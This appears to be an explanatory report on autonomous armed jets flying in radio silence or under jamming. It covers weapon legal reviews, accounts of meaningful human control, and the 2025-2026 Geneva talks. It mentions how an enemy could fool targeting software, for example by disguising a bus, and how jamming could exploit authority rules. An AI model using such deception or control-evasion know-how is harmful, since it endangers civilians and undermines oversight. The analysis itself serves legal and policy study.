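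Buchan adds that a good test record may not be enough when developers cannot explain why software behaves as it does. Software may also fail in surroundings that were missing from its training data, and an enemy can disguise a school bus so that the software mistakes it for a military vehicle. An operator in contact with the weapon might notice the trick on the video. Buchan suggests that reviewers who remain unsatisfied could restrict such a weapon to defence or to predictable surroundings, or require direct human control throughout. Requiring direct control would rule out full silence, and the jet would have to break off if it were jammed.

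### Turning test results into a time limit

A reviewer can use the results to work out how long the jet may go without a human look. Let $\lambda$ be the rate at which civilians arrive, $m$ the share of arrivals the jet fails to notice, and $r$ the highest acceptable chance of attacking with unnoticed newcomers present. With the formula for how quickly a human look goes out of date, the longest permissible gap is

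$$t = -\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\left(1-\frac{r}{m}\right)$$

No legal rule gives a value for $r$, and the acceptable risk rises with the military importance of the target. The table sets $r$ at 2 percent and uses the three invented arrival rates from the discussion of precautions.

| Place | Longest gap if the jet cannot recognise civilians | Longest gap if it misses one arrival in ten |
|---|---|---|
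| Remote road at night | 61 minutes | 11 hours |
| Farm by day | 6 minutes | 67 minutes |
| Refugee road | 1 minute | 13 minutes |

On these figures, the half-hour gap at the farm would be far too long for a jet that cannot recognise people but acceptable for one that usually can. The file on the silent mode therefore depends heavily on the staged buses. The same limit applies to the jammed mode, but planners of a silent flight can meet it by scheduling a picture, while a jammed jet would have to track the time itself and turn back.

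A reviewer could limit the types of target to objects that are military by nature, such as missile launchers. The ICRC (2026) proposed this limit again for UN talks on autonomous weapons held from 31 August to 4 September, together with a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly.

Buchan would have the reviewer give commanders a checklist of suitable conditions. His example is a driverless vehicle with a machine gun that tells soldiers from civilians well at low speed in good weather but badly at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. For the jet, the checklist would include the longest permitted silence. But a commander may forget written limits or never receive them, so a design change would be safer where possible. If the reviewer insists on a receiver that nobody can switch off in flight, the force can still order listen-only silence but not full silence.

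### When the silence grows longer

An air force that has approval for 30 minutes of silence may later want 90. The UK Ministry of Defence would require a further review, since it reviews any change in a system's use or capability. Buchan asks for a new review only after a material change. Making a drone lighter to save fuel would not count, but letting defensive software pursue attackers into their own networks would. Tripling the silence seems closer to the software example, because the tests may never have covered a silence that long.

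The Lieber Institute's *AWS Legal Review Series*, published by the US Military Academy at West Point, describes a process in which lawyers advise the designers at the start, decide on legality before use, and then monitor the weapon in use. That last stage would suit radio silence, because lawyers could compare the silences that commanders order with those the testers examined. Buchan argues that Article 36 does not require continuous review of AI weapons, but even under his narrower reading, someone still has to notice when a change has happened.

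### What an approval cannot settle

Approving a weapon does not make any particular attack with it lawful. Reviewers can foresee that civilians may turn up at a farm, but not whether a bus will be there at 14:30 or how much the launcher will matter that day. Buchan gives the example of a soldier who fires into dense woodland because she hears something move. The attack is probably indiscriminate if she knows nothing else, but probably not if she is crossing enemy territory and has intelligence reports that the enemy plans to attack from those trees. Her rifle has passed the same review in either case. The commander who sends the jet must likewise carry out the duties that apply to each attack, using what is known at the time.

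A reviewer cannot decide whether a commander was right to order silence, because that depends on which enemy receivers were listening at the time and what the force would have lost if one had detected the jet. A review covers the legality of the weapon and its expected use, not efficiency, cost or policy. A reviewer can approve a silent mode for up to half an hour over open country without accepting that the force ever needs it. A commander who stays within that limit may still have had no good reason to refuse a picture from the weapon.

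### How few states show their work

Fewer than 20 countries are known to review new weapons, according to Buchan's 2026 article, the newest publication to give a count. Even if all of them were parties to the Protocol, they would make up less than one in eight of its parties. But the figure comes from *Keeping up with conflict*, a July 2019 article in The Strategist, so it may be out of date. Some states may also review weapons without disclosing it.

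Even fewer states describe how they review weapons. In 2006, Lawand had the published procedures of six states. SIPRI (2017) compiled descriptions from nine: the United States, New Zealand, Britain and six other European countries, including Germany and Sweden. Australia has also released a guide, dated April 2024.

These procedures do not show what reviews have concluded. The US Department of Defense says it generally does not publish its lawyers' advice, which may contain classified information or trade secrets. However, a US official told an ICRC meeting in 2001 that the public could obtain most of the reviews on request. No treaty rule requires a state to release its conclusions. The campaign group Article 36 (2016), named after the treaty provision, points out that there is also no international body to check compliance and no agreed standard for a review.

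Outsiders usually cannot tell whether a state's lawyers have reviewed an armed aircraft for use with its transmitter off as well as on. A state could disclose this with little risk. It would have more reason to keep secret how long the aircraft may search in silence, because an enemy who knew the limit could hide a launcher until the aircraft had to leave.

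## Can human control be meaningful when nobody can step in?

A jet can pass its legal review and still attack when nobody can stop it. Many governments and campaigners object to that. They want people to keep "meaningful human control" over force, a phrase the campaign group Article 36 brought into the debate on autonomous weapons in 2013. People who use the phrase disagree about whether control must last until the strike or can end at launch.

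### Four accounts of control

In its 2013 papers, Article 36 asked for meaningful control over each individual attack. This required that the people responsible have adequate information about the target area and the weapon's effects, that a person take a positive step to start the attack, and that somebody be accountable for the outcome. These conditions do not include a way to call the weapon back, but a long silent flight makes the information condition harder to meet, since what the planners knew at launch may no longer be true at the target. In later comments on the UN talks in Geneva, Article 36 (2024) wrote that states must not permit any weapon "or practice in the use of force" without such control. The word "practice" would cover an order to fly an otherwise acceptable aircraft in a way that removes control.

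Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre set a more permissive standard in a 2015 paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Under their standard, operators must make informed, conscious decisions to use a weapon. They must know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to be sure that the attack is lawful. Designers must have tested the weapon, and the force must have trained its operators, well enough for them to control its use effectively. An attack that nobody can stop may meet all three conditions.

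In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing, neither of which requires an operator who can step in. A system meets the tracking condition if its behaviour responds to the relevant human reasons and to the relevant facts around it. It meets the tracing condition if at least one person who designed or used it understands what it can do and accepts moral responsibility for its actions. By these conditions, a live video link does not guarantee control, because an operator may approve every request without understanding it. A jet under radio silence could be under control if it reliably held fire whenever its planners would have wanted it to.

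The ICRC proposes to maintain human control by limiting the weapon's targets, surroundings, area and duration of use, combined with supervision or, where necessary, a way for the weapon to disable itself. It argues that the user of such a weapon doesn't know exactly what it will strike, or when, and that the limits leave fewer possible strikes to judge beforehand. It points out that armed forces already use most autonomous weapons in roughly this way, often fixed in place and with a human supervisor.

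The table applies these accounts to a jet flying in full silence. The entries are inferences.

| Is the jet under meaningful control? | Searching empty ocean for warships | Searching near the farm, with software that can't recognise people | Searching near the farm, with software that reliably can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Probably, if the area is small and the flight short | No | Doubtful, because no person knows about the bus |
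| Horowitz and Scharre | Yes | No, unless the planners have good reason to expect nobody there | Yes, if tests and training justify the planners' trust |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Yes | No | Yes, if a responsible person understands the software |
| ICRC | Yes, if supervision is not feasible and the jet can disable itself | No | No, because civilians may be present |

The disagreement is mostly in the last column, over whether software that detects the bus can replace a person who knows about it. None of the four accounts makes control depend on why contact ended, so any difference between jamming and chosen silence must come from how each affects the planners' knowledge, the software or the limits.

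### The same absence at the moment of attack

If nobody can stop the jet at 14:30, it may not seem to matter whether a jammer or an order cut the link, since the families on the bus are in the same danger either way. Robert Work, the US deputy defense secretary from 2014 to 2017, comes closest to this view. Work (2021) argues in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* that a deliberate human decision to carry out a lawful attack satisfies the American standard of appropriate human judgment, provided the weapon's choice of target follows directly from that decision. He considers supervision after launch optional. Work doesn't discuss radio silence, so it is an inference that he would treat the two causes alike.

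He supports his view with the example of a bomb dispenser that releases 40 small munitions over a group of vehicles. Each one finds its own target within seconds, and supervising them would take 40 operators. That is a good reason not to require supervision of every weapon, but the scene has little time to change in those seconds, as with an artillery shell.

Work's own history includes a weapon much more like the jet. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States developed the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS) to hunt missile launchers that fired and then hid. It could fly up to 70 miles, search 62 square miles and attack anything that matched its library of targets. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because its leaders feared it would hit the wrong things, especially as the search grew longer or wider. Work writes that a data link would have solved the problem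 but added cost and new vulnerabilities. So senior officials did not think a human decision at launch was enough for this kind of mission.

The cause of the lost contact can also matter under Work's principles. He requires whoever authorises an attack to have enough information about its surroundings, including whether civilians are present. He also suggests building in points at which a person checks progress, where this is "feasible and valuable". Planners can schedule a listening window as one of these points during a silent flight, but a jammer may block it. Chosen silence and jamming therefore remove contact equally only if both are complete and are compared at the moment of attack.

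### Giving up control that was available

One can argue that radio silence is worse than jamming because the commander chooses to give up control instead of losing it to the enemy. This is an inference, with some support from Article 36's objection to practices that remove control. But Article 36 would object just as much to a force that knowingly sent an autonomous weapon into heavy jamming.

A commander who can't step in may still be responsible for an attack. Devitt's *Meaningful Human Command* (2023) sets out the usual conditions for moral responsibility, under which people are not responsible for a decision if somebody coerced them, if they could not have foreseen the outcome, or if circumstances beyond their control left them unable to decide. Jamming can give a commander at least a partial excuse. An order to stay silent can't, because the commander chose the silence and signed the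 plan. Responsibility is therefore easier to trace to a person when the silence was chosen than when the enemy jammed the link.

Devitt notes that people are sometimes said to have meaningful control when they are morally and legally responsible for what they decide with a machine. If that were all control meant, chosen radio silence would be better than jamming. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) argues instead that people can be meaningfully responsible only if they have meaningful control. The campaign has the stronger case for the families, because knowing whom to blame after a strike does not prevent it.

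The best defense of deliberate radio silence is that soldiers often choose methods that give them less information. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, compares infantry clearing a trench with a helicopter crew supporting them. The infantry can see whether an enemy soldier is too badly wounded to fight, so the law expects more of them. The crew see less but may still lawfully attack from the air. A method does not become unlawful just because it makes a person's status harder to determine.

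But according to the same article, what the law expects of attackers depends partly on how easily they can gather information. A helicopter crew would have to land to learn what the infantry know. The silent jet may already have the bus on camera and would only have to send the picture. The strength of the reply therefore depends, as with feasible precautions, on how dangerous a short transmission would be. A commander who had control available needs a good reason for giving it up, but its availability doesn't show that the reason is bad.

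### Knowing in advance that contact will end

Planned silence also has an advantage over jamming because everybody knows contact will end. Planners who will hear nothing after 14:00 have to treat their instructions as final. Operators who expect to approve each strike may be less careful. Suppose they let the jet search within 20 kilometres of the farm because a person will look at every target it finds. If a jammer then cuts the link and the jet is allowed to continue alone, it can still search that whole area, but nobody will check its targets.

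The argument that silence is better for this reason is again an inference, but Devitt's work on slow operations supports part of it. She points out that people struggle to stay alert when a machine does almost nothing for a long time. A live link during a 90-minute flight does not guarantee that anybody is paying attention when the bus arrives, and careful thought before take-off may be better than a quick check by a bored operator.

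In *Maintaining Command and Control (C2) of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the American military lawyers Cherry and Johnson compare an autonomous weapon to a platoon of Marines, which decides for itself how to carry out a mission but stays within its orders, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent. Commanders have always controlled out-of-reach units by telling them beforehand what to achieve and what not to do. But Marines who find a bus beside the target can work out what their commander would have wanted, even if nobody mentioned buses, whereas the jet can do that only as far as its designers and planners have anticipated the case.

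Operators can also plan for jamming by writing a second, narrower set of limits that applies as soon as the link breaks. This removes most of the jammed jet's disadvantage compared with a silent flight, though only the silent flight's planners know in advance when contact will end.

Against that stands the length of the gap. Work describes an anti-ship version of the Tomahawk missile that searched the whole area its target could have reached since launch. For a target that moves at speed $v$ for a time $t$, that area is at most

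$$A = \pi v^2 t^2$$

so doubling the time since anybody last saw the target makes the area four times larger. A launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in an area the size of the LOCAAS search box, about 160 square kilometres, after only 11 minutes. After half an hour the area is about 1,260 square kilometres, and after 90 minutes about 11,300. Roads and hills would reduce these figures, but the pattern holds.

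A silent jet will probably lose contact earlier than a jammed one, so its planners must either accept a much larger search area or risk missing the launcher. Accepting a larger area weakens one of the main controls they have left, the limit on area. Planning ahead therefore helps when the silence is short or the target stays put. In a long hunt for a moving target, the extra time without contact probably reduces control more than planning increases it.

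### Directives written before launch

Devitt proposes that a force write an "advance control directive", a kind of contract setting out what an autonomous system may do, so that decisions before launch are more deliberate. The idea is modelled on the advance care directives that patients write in case they later become unable to decide about their treatment.

The document would come after people had worked with the system in development, exercises, trials and simulations, and were confident that it could identify legitimate targets and that they could answer for using it. Designers would slow down simulations of a system that reacts in milliseconds and speed up simulations of one that spends days doing nothing, so that the people in charge could follow what happens and judge the moments that matter.

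For the silent jet, planners could watch many versions of a 90-minute flight, each compressed into a few minutes, with buses, decoys and empty farmyards. The directive would then set the limits on the flight and name the person who approved them. Devitt offers a method for drawing up such a directive but does not say what legal or ethical limits it should contain.

The medical comparison is weaker than it looks. A patient who writes a directive accepts the risks for themselves, while a commander who writes one accepts them for families who have never heard of it. A doctor or relative can also interpret the patient's wishes when something unexpected happens, but nobody aboard the jet can interpret the commander's. A directive can still be much better than a vague order, and it would give investigators something to check afterwards. But its value to the people on the bus depends on whether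 the commander thought of a bus and whether the software can detect one.

### Reducing a weapon's authority when its information fails

Another approach limits what the weapon may do as its information gets worse. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, proposes the rule "Contract immediately, but recover deliberately." The software starts with a set of permitted actions, such as navigating, tracking a target or attacking it. If it loses something a permission depends on, such as a reliable position or a fresh view of the target, it loses that permission at once. It regains the permission only after the evidence has stayed good for some time, an independent source has confirmed it, or an operator has given new input.

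The slow recovery is meant to stop an enemy from exploiting the rule. Suppose a jammer transmits for five seconds, pauses for five and keeps repeating this. A weapon that regains its authority whenever the signal clears could attack during half the time. If it needs 30 seconds of good reception first, it never regains that authority. Oktenli also wants testers to record what the weapon is allowed to do at each moment of a simulated attack, and to check whether old evidence can carry over into a new decision.

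One objection is that an enemy could protect anything by jamming around it. Oktenli answers that leaving a weapon with full authority when its information is poor "converts uncertainty into permission". The weapon should lose only the permissions whose supporting evidence has failed, so that it can still track a target, move elsewhere or return. It could also still attack some kinds of target if several of its own sensors agreed. This reduces the problem, but a good jammer will still protect a roadside launcher from a weapon that needs fresh outside confirmation before attacking it.

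Oktenli wrote his rule for links that fail, so designers would have to decide whether it also covers chosen silence. If losing contact with the operator always removes permission to attack, a fully silent attack is impossible, because the jet loses permission as soon as the silence begins. If designers exempt planned silence, the software would allow an attack after an order to stop transmitting but forbid one after jamming, even though it would have equally little information in both cases. It would be more consistent to base permission on the time since a person last looked at the target, like the limit a weapon reviewer could set.

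A jet in listen-only silence can receive orders but cannot reply to check whether they are genuine. It should therefore immediately obey an order to stop, but require strong authentication before accepting an order that widens its limits. A forged stop order saves one target, while forged permission to attack could turn the jet on somebody else.

### What the Geneva text requires

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. From 2024 to 2026 its Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) drafted elements of a possible agreement. The group worked by consensus, so a few states could block wording that most others wanted.

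According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair asked members in 2025 whether people could exercise control indirectly, "for instance before the system autonomously selects and engages a target". The answer determines whether a fully silent attack can ever be under human control.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated 18 December, leans towards the view that human control can be meaningful even when nobody can step in. It calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which states should ensure by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks, among other measures. Planners can set all of these limits before launch. States should also ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it can destroy or deactivate itself. Because of the "or", a jet in full radio silence could comply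 by using a timer.

The draft does not address lost communications, whatever the cause, and the chair did not mention any such provision when presenting the final version in September 2026. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, the group had also moved the passage on control from the part about existing law to the part about duties specific to autonomous weapons. That makes it easier for a state to treat human control as a new demand rather than something the law already requires.

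Campaigners found the draft too weak. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) asked for an explicit ban on systems that inherently lack meaningful human control. Even that ban might not stop attacks made under radio silence, because a jet with a working receiver does not inherently lack human control. Article 36's wording would be harder to avoid because it covers practices as well as weapons.

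In the last week of talks, the chair set aside the paragraphs on the human role to be discussed informally as a package. According to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, the United States wanted flexibility on human judgment. The group adopted its report on 5 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) welcomed the report's statement that compliance with the law requires human control and judgment, but said Russia, the United States and others had weakened the text. The final version no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability.

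Those deletions matter more for a jet in radio silence than for a supervised one. An operator who can see an unpredictable weapon go wrong may be able to stop it. When nobody can step in, control means knowing beforehand how the weapon will behave. For this reason, the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had urged states to keep the requirements on predictability and reliability as essential to meaningful human control.

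One part of the outcome would make it harder to treat jamming as a special case. Before the group adopted its definition, the chair stated for the record that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on its intended purpose, according to a United Nations transcript of the closing day. A jet that normally waits for approval but can choose targets alone when jammed would therefore be an autonomous weapon even while its link works. The chair also distinguished a category of targets from a particular group that planners have picked out, much as the US directive does.

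At the same meeting, Turkey recorded its view that the references to control create no new legal standard and do not require constant, direct human control in every phase. It also understood one paragraph to allow autonomous functions within limits that a person had authorised beforehand, a reading that would cover most silent flights.

### The November 2026 decision

By September, 76 states had backed negotiations on binding rules, including 70 of the treaty's members, a majority. In a UN General Assembly committee in October, 163 states supported a call for negotiations. The treaty's members met in November to decide what to do with the experts' text. Seven of them (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N.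 talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

The conference ended on 21 November with less than that. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that members agreed to "develop" an instrument because some delegations objected to the word "negotiate". Government experts have two years to develop it and will also recommend whether it should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, as saying that a binding treaty was "still open". The ICRC regretted the outcome as a missed opportunity.

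The United States and Russia opposed binding rules. In September a Russian delegate had said that human control helps ensure compliance with the law but that each state should decide what form it takes, according to the United Nations transcript of the preparatory talks, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Under that approach a state could decide that a flight plan counts as control. Austria told the same meeting that people must always remain in control of autonomous weapons and warned against leaving the matter to many national interpretations. Britain wanted a mandate that kept the consensus, and China said it supported developing rules within the convention.

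A ban based on China's earlier position would not cover most silent aircraft. In 2018 China proposed five characteristics of lethal autonomous weapons, including that nobody can terminate the device once it has started and that it kills regardless of conditions and targets. Cherry and Johnson observe that a weapon would not qualify if it had some human involvement, could tell targets apart and carried fail-safes. A jet that flies in full silence but turns back after a set time would therefore fall outside the definition, although nobody could reach it in flight.

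The new experts could close the gap on lost communications with a small change to the December 2025 draft. If they replaced "and/or" with "and", a weapon would need both a way for people to deactivate it in time and a way to deactivate itself. A jet in listen-only silence could meet both conditions, while a jet in full silence would meet the first only during its listening windows. The experts would also have to decide whether a jet still meets the first condition when its receiver works but the enemy is jamming it.
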